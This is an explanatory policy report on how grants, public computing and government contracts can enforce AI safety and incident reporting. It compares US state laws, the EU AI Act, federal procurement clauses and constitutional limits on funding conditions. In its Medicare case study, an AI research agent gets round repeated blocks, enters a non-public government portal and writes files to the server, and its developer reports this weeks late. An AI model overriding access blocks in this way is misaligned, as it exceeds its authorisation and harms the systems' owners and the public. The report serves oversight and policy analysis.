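# Conditional public funding as a way to enforce AI safety reporting

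## What is a reporting obligation for AI, and how can public money enforce it?

A reporting obligation for AI is a duty to give a government or the public specified information about an AI system, such as test results, a safety plan or details of an incident. Since 2024 the European Union and three American states have placed such duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These laws rely mainly on fines for enforcement. Conditional public funding is another way to enforce such a duty. A government provides a grant, time on a public computer or a purchasing contract only if the recipient submits the required report. Governments have long set such conditions for hospitals, universities, states and countries that receive aid, but they have only begun to do so for AI developers.

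### What developers have to report

The other two states have largely copied the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. SB 53 covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it puts heavier duties on "large frontier developers", those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

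A large developer must publish a safety plan, or "frontier AI framework". The plan must explain how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that training adjusts, in effect the model itself). The company chooses its own danger thresholds but must then keep to the plan. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its tests for catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident such as a weapons attack or a model's escape from control. Smaller frontier developers publish only basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses. Large developers also assess the risks of using their models in-house and send a confidential summary to the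 state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another schedule that the company sets.

Companies must report incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must report within 24 hours to the appropriate police or safety agency. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring can count without any harm, but only if this happens outside a test and materially raises catastrophic risk. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments to the bill narrowed some incident categories to cases of actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

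New York softened its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in the same way. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers bring it closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment adopted the $500 million revenue threshold and cut the penalties by 90%. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

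Illinois followed in July 2026 and added an audit requirement that the other two lack. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), it is the first state to make large developers hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the start date for disclosure to the state and whistleblower protection, and 1 January 2028 for safety plans and audits. *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*, an article by da Costa that appeared before the governor signed, gives a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, starting in 2028.

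The European Union's AI Act also covers smaller models. A provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation ready for the European Commission's AI Office, unless the model is free and open-source and poses no "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk if training the model took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the provider must then also notify the Commission, test the model and report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets deadlines of two to fifteen days for these reports, depending on the harm.

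| Law | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for a serious incident | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | Starts 1 January 2027; plans and audits from 2028 | 72 hours from 2028 (pre-signing report) | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
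| EU, AI Act (general-purpose models) | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American fines are small relative to the revenue of the firms they apply to. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that only just counts as large, and a smaller share for bigger companies. The European maximum for the same developer would be at least fifteen times as high, and it rises with revenue.

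Congress has passed nothing comparable, but one pending bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows what a federal duty could contain. The July 2026 text, which its sponsors have since revised, counts stolen weights and loss of control as incidents whether or not anyone gets hurt. Large developers would publish a safety plan and pay for an outside audit every year. A developer is large if, over three years, it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI. This definition would cover a company that spends heavily for years before it sells much, whereas California's revenue threshold exempts such a company from the heavier duties.

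### A report that came twelve weeks late

In June 2026, OpenAI was using an AI agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, to research public spending on medicines. According to Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's September *Press conference* (2026), on 18 June the agent got round repeated blocks and entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It opened public and non-public files there and wrote files to the server. Albanese knew of no personal information among the files. OpenAI first told the government on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox.

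Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to build a timeline of the twelve-week delay. According to the timeline, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. The company therefore seems not to have known about the breach for up to eight weeks, and then knew for at least four more without reporting it. This second period lasted at least 29 days, nearly twice what California allows and almost ten times New York's limit. A deadline that runs from discovery, as California's does, can shorten only this second period, because it requires nothing of a developer that has not yet looked for a breach.

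Neither law would have helped. New York's had not yet taken effect. The breach probably does not count as an incident under SB 53, because nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the agent got past a website's blocks without, as far as anyone has reported, deceiving OpenAI. Even if it did count, SB 53 would have required OpenAI to tell California's government, but not Australia's. The July text of the FRONTIER Act might have covered the breach, depending on whether an agent that works around a website's refusals is out of its developer's control, which the definition leaves open.

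The delay mattered because OpenAI's email described a security hole that anyone else could have found and used during the summer. The hole let people make the server carry out instructions through the public interface, with no account or password. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, was already working on a repair four days after the email arrived. There were delays within the government too, where staff took a day and a half to notice the message and the prime minister's office did not hear of it for nine days.

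OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and conceded that it should have handled its response better. Albanese later called the direct effects minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), but his government now plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents. The official inquiry by the prime minister's department (PM&C), *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, judged both the timing and the method of the disclosure inadequate and recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with fixed deadlines.

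### What companies disclosed when silence cost nothing

Australia has not yet passed the law that would have set OpenAI a deadline, so the company chose when and how to report. Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models for dangerous capabilities, share information about risks, protect model weights and report publicly on safety. The companies faced no penalty for breaking these commitments, which makes them a broader test of what developers disclose when they can choose.

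Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. They then searched each company's publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence on each indicator, making 480 judgements in all. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places. Companies scored worst by far on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

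A zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, not that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report in public. Companies also have decent reasons to keep quiet about how they guard their weights, and some of the eleven hardly develop models at all. The scores therefore measure disclosure, which is what a reporting obligation is for, and are weak evidence of how safely anyone behaved. For about half of what the companies had promised, the researchers found too little public evidence. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, because nobody set up a way to monitor them or to tell the public how companies were carrying them out.

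Much of this is no longer voluntary. California now requires large developers to publish plans and test summaries, and the plans must cover the protection of unreleased weights, the worst-scoring area in the study. A company may redact details for security, but it must describe and justify what it removed. The legislature said it acted because some developers were not reporting consistently or fully enough. Voluntary promises may also have become less reliable. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accuses each of the three leading developers of having walked back or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. ARI is an advocacy group that campaigns for binding rules, so it has an interest in making this charge, but the charge fits what one would expect when breaking a promise carries no penalty.

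### How money can stand in for the fine

A funding condition is a requirement that a recipient must meet to receive or keep public money, computing time or a contract. The recipient can be a company, a university, a hospital, a state or a country.

Grants pay for work that a government wants done, and in AI they go mostly to universities and small firms. Public computing time is a grant in kind, useful to researchers who cannot afford to rent thousands of chips. SB 53 provides for a consortium to plan a public computing cluster, CalCompute, if the legislature funds it, but does not make access depend on safety reports. Under a contract, the government is a customer. This gives it a say over the terms, but because it wants the product, it also has a reason not to abandon the deal. Of these benefits, contracts are the most likely to affect frontier developers, which are more often government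 suppliers than grant recipients. Some public buyers already require AI disclosure in their contracts.

A buyer can add a reporting duty at several points. An eligibility floor bars bidders that do not report from competing. An evaluation preference gives extra points to bidders that report but does not require them to. A flow-down is a term that the main contractor must pass on to its subcontractors and suppliers. It matters when an agency buys a chatbot from a software reseller and has no contract with the developer of the underlying model.

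The threat to withhold any public benefit depends on five steps: someone writes the condition, the recipient certifies that it complies, someone checks, someone finds a breach, and the funder withholds the benefit. Suppose an agency pays a developer $4 million a year, in four instalments, to use a model. In return, the developer must file a safety summary each quarter and report incidents within 72 hours.

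An agency first has to word the reporting obligation, which is easy to get wrong. Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment state both its goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it, because the White House text often stated neither. If an agency copied California's definition of an incident, its contract would probably not cover a breach like the one in Australia. The US Constitution also limits what a public funder may demand in exchange for its money.

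Certification is the recipient's signed statement that it meets the condition, and it can carry legal liability if false. It costs the agency almost nothing. Once an executive has signed, a company that withholds required information has made a false statement to the government rather than merely failed to disclose something.

Someone then has to check compliance. The easiest thing to check is whether a report has arrived, and a payment gate makes this automatic because the agency does not process the next payment until it has the required report. In the invented contract, the agency withholds that quarter's $1 million if the summary is missing. But an empty report would also release the payment, which leaves room for gaming, or meeting the letter of a reporting condition while leaving out or distorting what it should reveal. To judge the substance of a report, an agency needs people who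 understand the models. Prins Ralson, the head of the Australian Computer Society, asked "Where are those people in the plan?" when Australia announced its new regulator and independent model tests.

Breaches are hardest to find when the obligation is to report incidents. A government buyer can notice that a scheduled quarterly summary is missing, but when no incident report arrives, it can't easily tell whether the contractor failed to report an incident or had none to report. Services Australia learned of the break-in to its own portal from the company whose agent had broken in. Outside audits, whistleblower protections and the sharing of reports between governments can partly address this problem. California's attorney general and emergency office may pass incident reports to the federal government, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains, so a federal buyer could in principle learn of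 an incident that its contractor had reported only to California. An official must still be willing to declare the breach, and that official may need the contractor's product or goodwill. The extreme case is called capture, in which a rule or its enforcer serves the regulated firms, or the officials in charge, instead of the public purpose.

Withholding means refusing, delaying or reducing a payment or benefit because the recipient did not meet the condition. One instalment of the invented contract equals California's maximum fine for a violation, and the agency could withhold it without suing. This comparison slightly overstates the agency's leverage, because a payment that comes a month late costs the developer far less than one that never comes, and the developer might respond by suspending the service. Funders often hesitate to withhold money, but if they keep paying a recipient that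 repeatedly fails to meet the condition, noncompliance becomes chronic.

### Whom a fine, a licence and a condition can reach

A fine applies to every company that fits the statute's definition, whether or not the company wants anything from the government, but a prosecutor has to pursue it. According to Wilson Sonsini's comparison of the three state laws, New York and Illinois expressly bar private lawsuits, and California lets only its attorney general seek civil penalties. The Illinois attorney general is the only enforcer of that state's law, according to Latham & Watkins, so nobody else can collect the penalty if that office does nothing.

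Legal definitions also leave gaps. New York's penalties apply to large frontier developers. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists exemptions for Empire AI, a consortium that gives research institutions shared computing power, and for universities engaged in academic AI research. Both depend on grants and public computing, so a funding condition could cover them even though the fines do not, if their models were considered risky enough to need it.

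A licence is stronger than either. The developer needs permission before it releases a model, so a missing report can block the release, and the rule covers everyone who wants to release in that territory. None of the three state laws requires a licence. ARI argues that the Trump administration created a licence requirement in practice in June 2026, when it restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. A licence without published rules is a poor way to enforce reporting, because the developer cannot know beforehand which test results would satisfy the government. After a model is released, the European Commission can order its provider to restrict it or withdraw it from the market.

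A funding condition binds only developers that want public money. A developer that takes no grants and sells nothing to the state can ignore it, however dangerous its models. But a condition needs a simpler legal framework than licensing does, and it is easier to apply to foreign developers. Australia would struggle to license what a laboratory in San Francisco does with an internal model, but it can decide whose software its own agencies buy. The PM&C reviewers reasoned similarly when they advised the government to keep encouraging frontier firms to set up research and training in Australia, "to maximise leverage", which suggests that Australia needs more leverage than it has.

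## Where is public money, computing or purchasing already tied to AI disclosure?

The clearest cases are in US federal purchasing. Since December 2025 the government has required companies that sell it AI to disclose a lot about their models, and one department can withhold payment if they don't. These rules mainly protect government data and keep political bias out of the models that agencies buy, so they produce safety information only as a side effect. A presidential order of June 2026 addresses dangerous capabilities, but participation is voluntary for developers.

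### A clause that follows the data

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other federal agencies use to buy commercial products. In late September 2026 it issued a standard clause for AI purchases, GSAR 552.239-7001, which took effect on 19 October. The GSA adopted the clause as a "class deviation", a departure from its own purchasing regulations for a whole category of contracts (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause remains policy until the GSA withdraws it or turns it into a formal rule after another round of public comment. Contracting officers, the officials who sign and manage contracts, may also add it to existing contracts.

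The GSA's AI contract clause is meant to safeguard government data inside AI systems, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). It covers purchases in which a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, is a material feature of the product and takes in or produces government data. That includes AI agents and document tools. The clause does not apply when a contractor uses a model only in its own internal systems. OpenAI's agent was doing research for OpenAI when it broke into the Medicare portal, so a clause like this would probably not have required OpenAI to report the breach, even if Australia had been buying its models on the same terms.

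Under the GSA's clause, a contractor has 72 hours to notify the contracting officer of a material violation. New York gives developers the same time to report a safety incident, but the GSA's deadline applies to breaches of contract terms, which need not involve any danger. A supplier would have to report mishandling an agency's files, but probably not the theft of its own model weights if the agency's files were untouched.

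A second deadline, closer to safety reporting, requires the contractor to tell the government within seven days about any material change that weakens the model's guardrails, makes its output more biased, or degrades its performance or truthfulness. According to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), the notice has to describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and what negative effects it found. The seven days begin when the contractor identifies the change, so an agency may already be using the weakened model when it receives the notice. A contractor that never tests its updates for weaker guardrails may have nothing to report, and California's incident deadline leaves the same gap.

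The GSA partly closes this gap by reserving the right to run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors the government chooses. The contractor must make best efforts to let it test the system as employees use it, rather than a separate demonstration version. An agency can therefore catch a chatbot that has started answering dangerous questions even if the supplier hasn't disclosed the problem. The tests can't reliably detect a theft of weights or a model's misbehavior inside the developer's own laboratory, because neither would necessarily affect the answers the agency gets.

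For AI agents, the clause also requires the contractor to supply a kind of activity log, with a summary of the agent's intermediate actions, the sources it retrieved, which models handled the request and which human reviewers had access. An agency could use this log to reconstruct how an agent got round a blocked web page. However, the duty covers only what the system performs and records, and the GSA warns that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". If a required function does not exist when the agency awards the contract, the contractor may offer an interim substitute while it makes best efforts to develop the function.

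A main contractor shows that it complies by passing the terms down to its subcontractors, collecting attestations (signed statements of compliance) from them and documenting how it vetted them. The June draft assigned these duties by role, so a company would have had them because it developed the model. The chip maker Nvidia objected that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the final clause defines a subcontractor as a firm that processes, transmits or handles government data.

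That rule makes sense for protecting data but works poorly for learning about dangerous models. The company that trained a model knows most about its capabilities, but it may never touch the agency's data. If a reseller runs the model on its own servers, the developer may fall outside the flow-down. The reseller must then notify the government of weakened guardrails, which it can learn about only from the developer. The clause already allows for this dependence when a model is due for retirement. A contractor must normally make reasonable efforts to give the agency 30 days to try out the successor to a major version, or 15 days for a minor one. When another company controls the retirement date, the contractor need only pass on that company's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor once it is available.

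The government can suspend its use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the supplier had dealt with the performance problem. The GSA also softened one financial consequence, so that if the government terminates for cause, the contractor's liability for decommissioning the system cannot exceed 25% of the affected order. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, still said that parts of the clause could make it harder for technology companies to take part in the public market (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). Trade groups have an interest in saying so, but a purchasing condition works only if the supplier wants the sale.

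### Disclosure to prove that a model is unbiased

An earlier set of rules addresses political bias. It began with a July 2025 presidential order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which set two "Unbiased AI Principles" for models that the government buys. The models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and they must be ideologically neutral. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to write the principles into their contracts. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending and purchasing policy.

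Every agency that invites bids for a large language model must now ask for four things: an acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; guidance for users; and a way for users to complain about biased output. Only the card is likely to contain much about safety. It is the developer's own summary of the product, and Vought notes that such cards often include identified risks, the steps taken to address them and test scores. California already requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk tests, so they will usually have this document ready.

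An agency may ask for more if its plans for the model warrant it. Vought's list of extras includes:

- training steps that affect factual accuracy, and the standing instructions that shape the model's answers;
- the kinds of output that the developer's filters block;
- red teaming, in which people deliberately attack a model to expose its faults;
- any training that took place outside the United States;
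- changes made to comply with a foreign government's regulation;
- the results and methods of bias tests.

This list includes red teaming as a way to find biased output, though it is also a standard way to look for dangerous capabilities. Vought tells agencies to limit extra questions to matters directly relevant to the two principles, and to avoid compelling suppliers to hand over sensitive technical data such as model weights. This guidance gives little support to an official who wants to ask whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

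Under the memo's enforcement provision, agencies should identify the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment, so that a supplier that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The wording supports the second criticism, since agencies "should, to the extent practicable" add the terms to existing contracts, at the latest before extending them. Vought also concedes that when an agency buys through a reseller, what it can find out depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. The memo lapses in December 2027 unless the OMB renews it.

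In May 2026, the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) turned the memo into contract language by instructing contracting officers to insert a clause into new AI contracts. The clause requires more safety information than the memo does. The contractor must document the system's known risks and failure modes, and give written notice before making material changes to safety policies, training data or model architecture that are likely to affect the safety of what the government receives. If the department asks, the contractor must also describe the red teaming and adversarial testing it did before deployment, not just its tests for bias.

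It also sets out the procedure for withholding payment. Both sides agree that the government has to accept and pay for the work only if the contractor meets its transparency duties. If the department reasonably finds a material failure, it can issue a written notice, and the contractor then has a set period to submit a plan to correct the failure and carry it out at its own expense. A contractor that misses the deadline can lose payment for the affected work. The department can also switch off particular AI functions, record the failure in the contractor's performance history, which other agencies consult when choosing suppliers, and terminate the contract.

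Of the purchasing rules described here, this clause is the closest to a funding condition for AI safety reporting, but it requires contractors to provide the most useful safety information only on request. A contractor that is never asked about its red teaming can comply without disclosing it. For incident reporting, the clause requires contractors only to give users a way to report bad output and to send the department periodic summaries if it wants them. Those summaries would not include the theft of model weights unless a user reported it.

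The department's clause passes down to subcontractors at every tier and, unlike the GSA's, does not depend on who handles the data. But it applies only where AI is a predominant function of the purchase, and it excludes national security systems and management and operating contracts. Companies and universities run most of the department's national laboratories under management and operating contracts, and those laboratories house some of the world's largest public supercomputers. The department says it left these contracts out because the policy is difficult to apply to research, and it promises further guidance.

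### Voluntary tests of dangerous capabilities

The government has sought to learn what the most capable models can do through separate agreements under which developers let it test their models. None of these rules began with that aim. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) traces the history. Since 2024, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, has evaluated OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before and after release. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, by which time CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments.

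*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets up a second system, focused on cyberattacks. It requires officials to develop a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may ask for this decision while they are still developing a model, and may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. They may also help choose which partners get early access.

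SB 53 makes a developer describe its own tests, whereas the order lets the government run a test itself, so a developer cannot leave out an awkward result. But the order covers only cyber capabilities, and developers can decline to take part without breaking any rule. It sets a maximum period of access but no minimum. It also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance of new models.

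Outsiders cannot tell how the arrangement works. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that officials finalised the voluntary framework in August without releasing it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) had earlier found that the White House planned to share the details only with selected companies. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers and who has access to it as unknown. Officials also told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put the new system in place, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report, cited by Tillipman, from a week after Trump signed the order.

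| Arrangement | Main purpose | Safety information the government can get | If the company does not cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSA clause | Protect government data | Notice of weakened guardrails within seven days; its own tests | Suspension or termination |
| OMB memo | Keep bias out of purchased models | A model, system or data card, often with risks and test scores | Termination if the supplier refuses to correct a violation |
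| Energy Department clause | Keep bias out of purchased models | Known risks; advance notice of some changes; red-teaming details on request | Withheld payment, suspension or termination |
| June 2026 order | Find and manage dangerous cyber capabilities | Access to the model before wider release | No penalty in the order |

In the table, the arrangement aimed most directly at dangerous capabilities has no penalty, and the rules that do have penalties serve other aims.

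### How buying could make the tests compulsory

Tillipman expects government purchasing to turn voluntary evaluation into a requirement. She thinks this could happen even if the order's promise not to create a licence is sincere, because agencies don't need licensing powers to decide what they buy. Frontier developers already sell to the government and want to sell it more. They had also seen it try to bar Anthropic from federal business after a contract dispute earlier in the year, so they knew it might try to exclude them too if they defied it. She describes three ways evaluation could become a condition of purchase, from the most formal to the least.

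Congress could write the disclosure requirement into law. One precedent is Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which requires federal agencies to buy information technology that people with disabilities can use. Companies that wanted federal business had to document that their products conformed. Other large buyers then began to ask for the same documents, and many companies found it cheaper to make one accessible product than to maintain separate federal and commercial versions, so a rule that covered only government purchases changed products sold throughout the market.

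In her second pathway, the president issues an order, the OMB turns it into instructions, and agencies turn those into contract terms. The rules on biased AI took this route, and the Energy Department's clause came nine and a half months after the July 2025 order. On the same timetable, the June 2026 order would produce a contract clause in about March 2027, without a vote in Congress. In a memorandum issued within days of the June order, the president has already told defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with firms whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the memorandum's AI policies.

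The third needs no general rule. An individual agency can make participation in the evaluations a criterion for a particular contract, or consider it when deciding whether a bidder is responsible enough to do the work. A main contractor can demand the same of the companies that supply its models. It has good reason to, because if it certifies that it meets the contract's terms and a supplier's failure makes that false, it may face a claim under the False Claims Act, the federal law against defrauding the government.

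An agency that wants companies to participate can make participation an eligibility floor or a preference in scoring bids. Tillipman calls the preference a "discriminator" and thinks it is often more powerful at first, because companies respond to it before anyone has announced a requirement. Suppose an agency scores bids out of 100 and reserves 10 points for models that have gone through the government's evaluation. One bidder took part and earns 80 of the other 90 points, for a total of 90. Its rival has the better product and earns 85, but loses because it stayed out of the evaluation. The rival will probably take part next time. Once all serious bidders take part, the preference no longer separates them, and the agency can turn it into a floor without losing anyone it wanted to buy from.

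The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which assesses the security of cloud computing services, followed a similar course. It started as OMB guidance to agencies, soon became a practical necessity for companies selling them cloud services, and was later written into statute. Defence cybersecurity certification also grew from a general policy into a contract requirement. Agencies rely on central schemes like these because few can do the technical work themselves, and Tillipman argues that AI fits the pattern. No purchasing official wants to be responsible for choosing a model that causes a major breach, and a government evaluation helps them defend their choice if one occurs. In March 2026, CAISI agreed to support the evaluation of models for USAi, the GSA's platform on which agencies try out and adopt AI, so testing and purchasing are already linked.

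Tillipman's argument is persuasive about what agencies can do but weaker as a forecast. She chose precedents that became requirements, so they cannot show how many voluntary schemes faded away instead. Section 508 and FedRAMP also gave suppliers a public standard to work towards, whereas the NSA's threshold is classified, and designation as a covered frontier model signals risk rather than approval. Tillipman acknowledges this difficulty and answers that having gone through the process is itself the credential. That may be enough to win a contract, but an agency that knows only that a model took part does not know what the testers found. A purchase requirement of this kind could therefore produce full participation and almost no safety reporting to the agencies that use the models.

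### Grants and public computing

The June order also directs the OMB to check whether existing grant programmes have money for applicants developing AI that finds software vulnerabilities. This steers money towards security work, but the order does not require recipients to report on the safety of the resulting AI.

The United States offers public computing for AI through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), the European Union through its AI Factories, and the United Kingdom through the AI Research Resource. These programmes chiefly serve academics, start-ups and smaller firms. Frontier developers train their largest models on chips they own or rent commercially, using far more than a public programme normally allots to one user. Even a strict reporting condition on public computing would therefore put little pressure on them. It would put more pressure on university groups and young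 companies that could not afford to train their models elsewhere, some of which will eventually produce important models.

SB 53 does not tie access to CalCompute, California's planned public computing cluster, to the act's reporting duties. The legislature would have gained little from the large developers by linking the two, but it could have asked smaller users of the cluster for test results that the act does not otherwise require from them.

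The June order also points to a benefit that frontier developers might value more, which is introductions to new customers. It directs the government's cybersecurity agency to help federal, state and local authorities, and operators of essential services such as rural hospitals and community banks, get access to security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". Developers cannot easily buy such introductions. The government could reserve them for companies that share their safety tests, although the order does not require this.

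### Proposals for a safety condition

Some groups want to openly make safety a condition of government purchasing. In May 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for binding AI rules, proposed that the government require safety review for its AI contracts. Such a rule would set a minimum requirement for winning contracts, and its value would depend on who does the reviewing and whether anyone else can see the standard.

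Tillipman's own proposal deals mainly with those two questions. She would make CAISI responsible for a published method of testing frontier models and let accredited outside assessors carry out the tests. The NSA would contribute its knowledge of threats in a confidential annex instead of controlling the decision. She accepts that the test questions must stay secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass. But buyers, competitors and courts should be able to find out what a designation means, particularly if a company loses a contract because of it. Using several assessors would also address a reasonable worry about her plan, that a single office with early access to every frontier model would attract spies and companies seeking influence.

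Tillipman acknowledges that CAISI lacks the resources and legal backing for the role the plan needs it to fill, and she looks to Congress to provide both.

A more modest condition could combine rules already in force. An agency could require each supplier of a frontier model to send it the safety plan and test summaries that California requires large developers to publish, along with a copy of any incident report filed there. It could enforce this with the Energy Department's procedure for withholding payment. Developers would have almost no new paperwork, which should make the terms easier to negotiate. The agency would learn of incidents directly from its supplier, although California's narrow definition of an incident would probably still exclude a breach like the one in Australia.

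## What conditions does the law allow?

American law lets Congress attach a reporting duty to almost any money it spends, as long as it states the duty clearly and the duty relates to the purpose of the money. Agencies also have wide freedom to ask for safety information about the models they buy. Conditions are harder to defend legally when they reach a recipient's activities outside the funded work or when officials add them without authority from Congress. States have some protections that companies probably lack.

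### Conditions on states

Suppose that Congress wanted every state to adopt an AI reporting law like California's. The Supreme Court does not let Congress order state legislatures to pass laws, but Congress may pay them to. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Court upheld a statute that withheld part of a state's federal highway money if the state let people under 21 buy alcohol. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Funding Conditions* (2026), a guide by Congress's own research staff, sets out four tests that courts apply to such conditions:

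1. Congress must state the condition clearly enough for the recipient to know what it is accepting.
2. The condition must relate to the purpose of the funded programme.
3. The pressure on a state must not amount to compulsion.
4. The condition must not lead the recipient to violate some other part of the Constitution.

The money must also serve the general welfare, but courts leave that judgement almost entirely to Congress.

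The clear-notice rule comes from *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981). A federal law that funded state services for people with developmental disabilities declared that these people had a right to "appropriate treatment" in the least restrictive setting. The Court held that states which took the money did not have to provide such treatment, because Congress had stated a policy without making it a condition. It compared a funding law to a contract and reasoned that a state cannot knowingly accept terms it has no way to find out. Recipients should expect to lose money if they break a condition, but Congress has to spell out any more unusual penalty, such as a right for private citizens to sue them.

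This rule could cause trouble for AI reporting, because Congress would probably want to let an agency decide which tests a developer must report and when a model counts as out of control. The answers will change with the technology. Between 2022 and 2024, three federal appeals courts ruled against a condition in a pandemic relief law that barred states from using the money to "indirectly" offset tax cuts, because Congress had not said what that meant. The Treasury had written regulations to explain the condition, but the courts disagreed about whether an agency's regulations can ever fill such a gap. It is safer for Congress to put at least a workable definition in the statute and let the agency update the details.

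The second test is easy to pass. The Supreme Court has never struck down a condition for being unrelated to the purpose of the funding, and in *Dole* it was enough that both the drinking age and the highway grants served safe travel between states. An incident-reporting law would clearly relate to a grant for AI research or for protecting state computer systems, but much less to a grant for school meals.

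Whether a funding condition is coercive depends largely on how much money a state stands to lose. South Dakota risked 5% of certain highway grants, which came to less than half a percent of its budget, and the Court called this "relatively mild encouragement". In *National Federation of Independent Business (NFIB) v. Sebelius* (2012), states stood to lose all their federal money for Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes, if they refused to extend it to more people under the Affordable Care Act. That money made up more than 10% of most states' total revenue, and seven of the nine justices found the threat unconstitutional.

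Chief Justice Roberts objected in *NFIB* to the amount of money at stake, and also because Congress had in effect created a new programme and used money that states already depended on to make them join it. The line between the two cases remains vague, and *NFIB* is still the only case in which the Supreme Court has found a funding condition coercive. Congress could therefore offer states new money to adopt AI reporting laws, or put a small part of a related grant at risk, with little danger of losing in court.

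### Conditions on companies and universities

A company or private university can also insist on clear notice, and probably on a connection between the condition and the money. It can't rely on the coercion rule, which protects the independence of state governments. When a group of nursing homes objected to conditions on their Medicare and Medicaid payments, a district court answered that their dependence on the money was their own doing. A developer that earned half its revenue from federal contracts might well be told the same.

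A funding condition binds only those who accept it. In *Landor v. Louisiana Department of Corrections and Public Safety* (2026), a prisoner sued two prison officials personally under a religious freedom law that applies to federally funded prisons. The Supreme Court ruled against him because the officials' employer, not the officials themselves, had accepted the money. By the same reasoning, a reseller that accepts a reporting condition does not make the model's developer liable for breaking it. To bind the developer, the reseller needs it to sign a flow-down term, which passes the condition on to it.

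Private recipients get most of their protection from the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions. The government may refuse someone a benefit for many reasons, but it may not use the benefit to make them give up a constitutional right. The doctrine protects both contractors and grant recipients. The right that matters most for reporting is freedom of speech, which includes the freedom not to speak. Two Supreme Court cases outline which conditions on speech a funder may impose.

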